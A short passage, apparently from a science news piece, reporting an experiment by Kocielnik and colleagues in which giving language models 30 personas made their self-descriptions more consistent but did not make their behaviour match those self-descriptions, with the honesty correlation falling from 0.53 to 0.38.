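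Kocielnik and colleagues then tested whether giving the models a stable character would make their behaviour match their self-descriptions. They instructed the models to play 30 different people, described by occupation, background and personality. The self-descriptions generally became more consistent between conversations, but none of the nine models that had lacked a clearly positive link between self-description and behaviour gained one. For honesty, the average correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A developer who gives a model a persona in this way therefore can't assume that it will behave as it describes itself. Fine-tuning might strengthen the link, since it changes the weights, but this experiment only varied the instructions.
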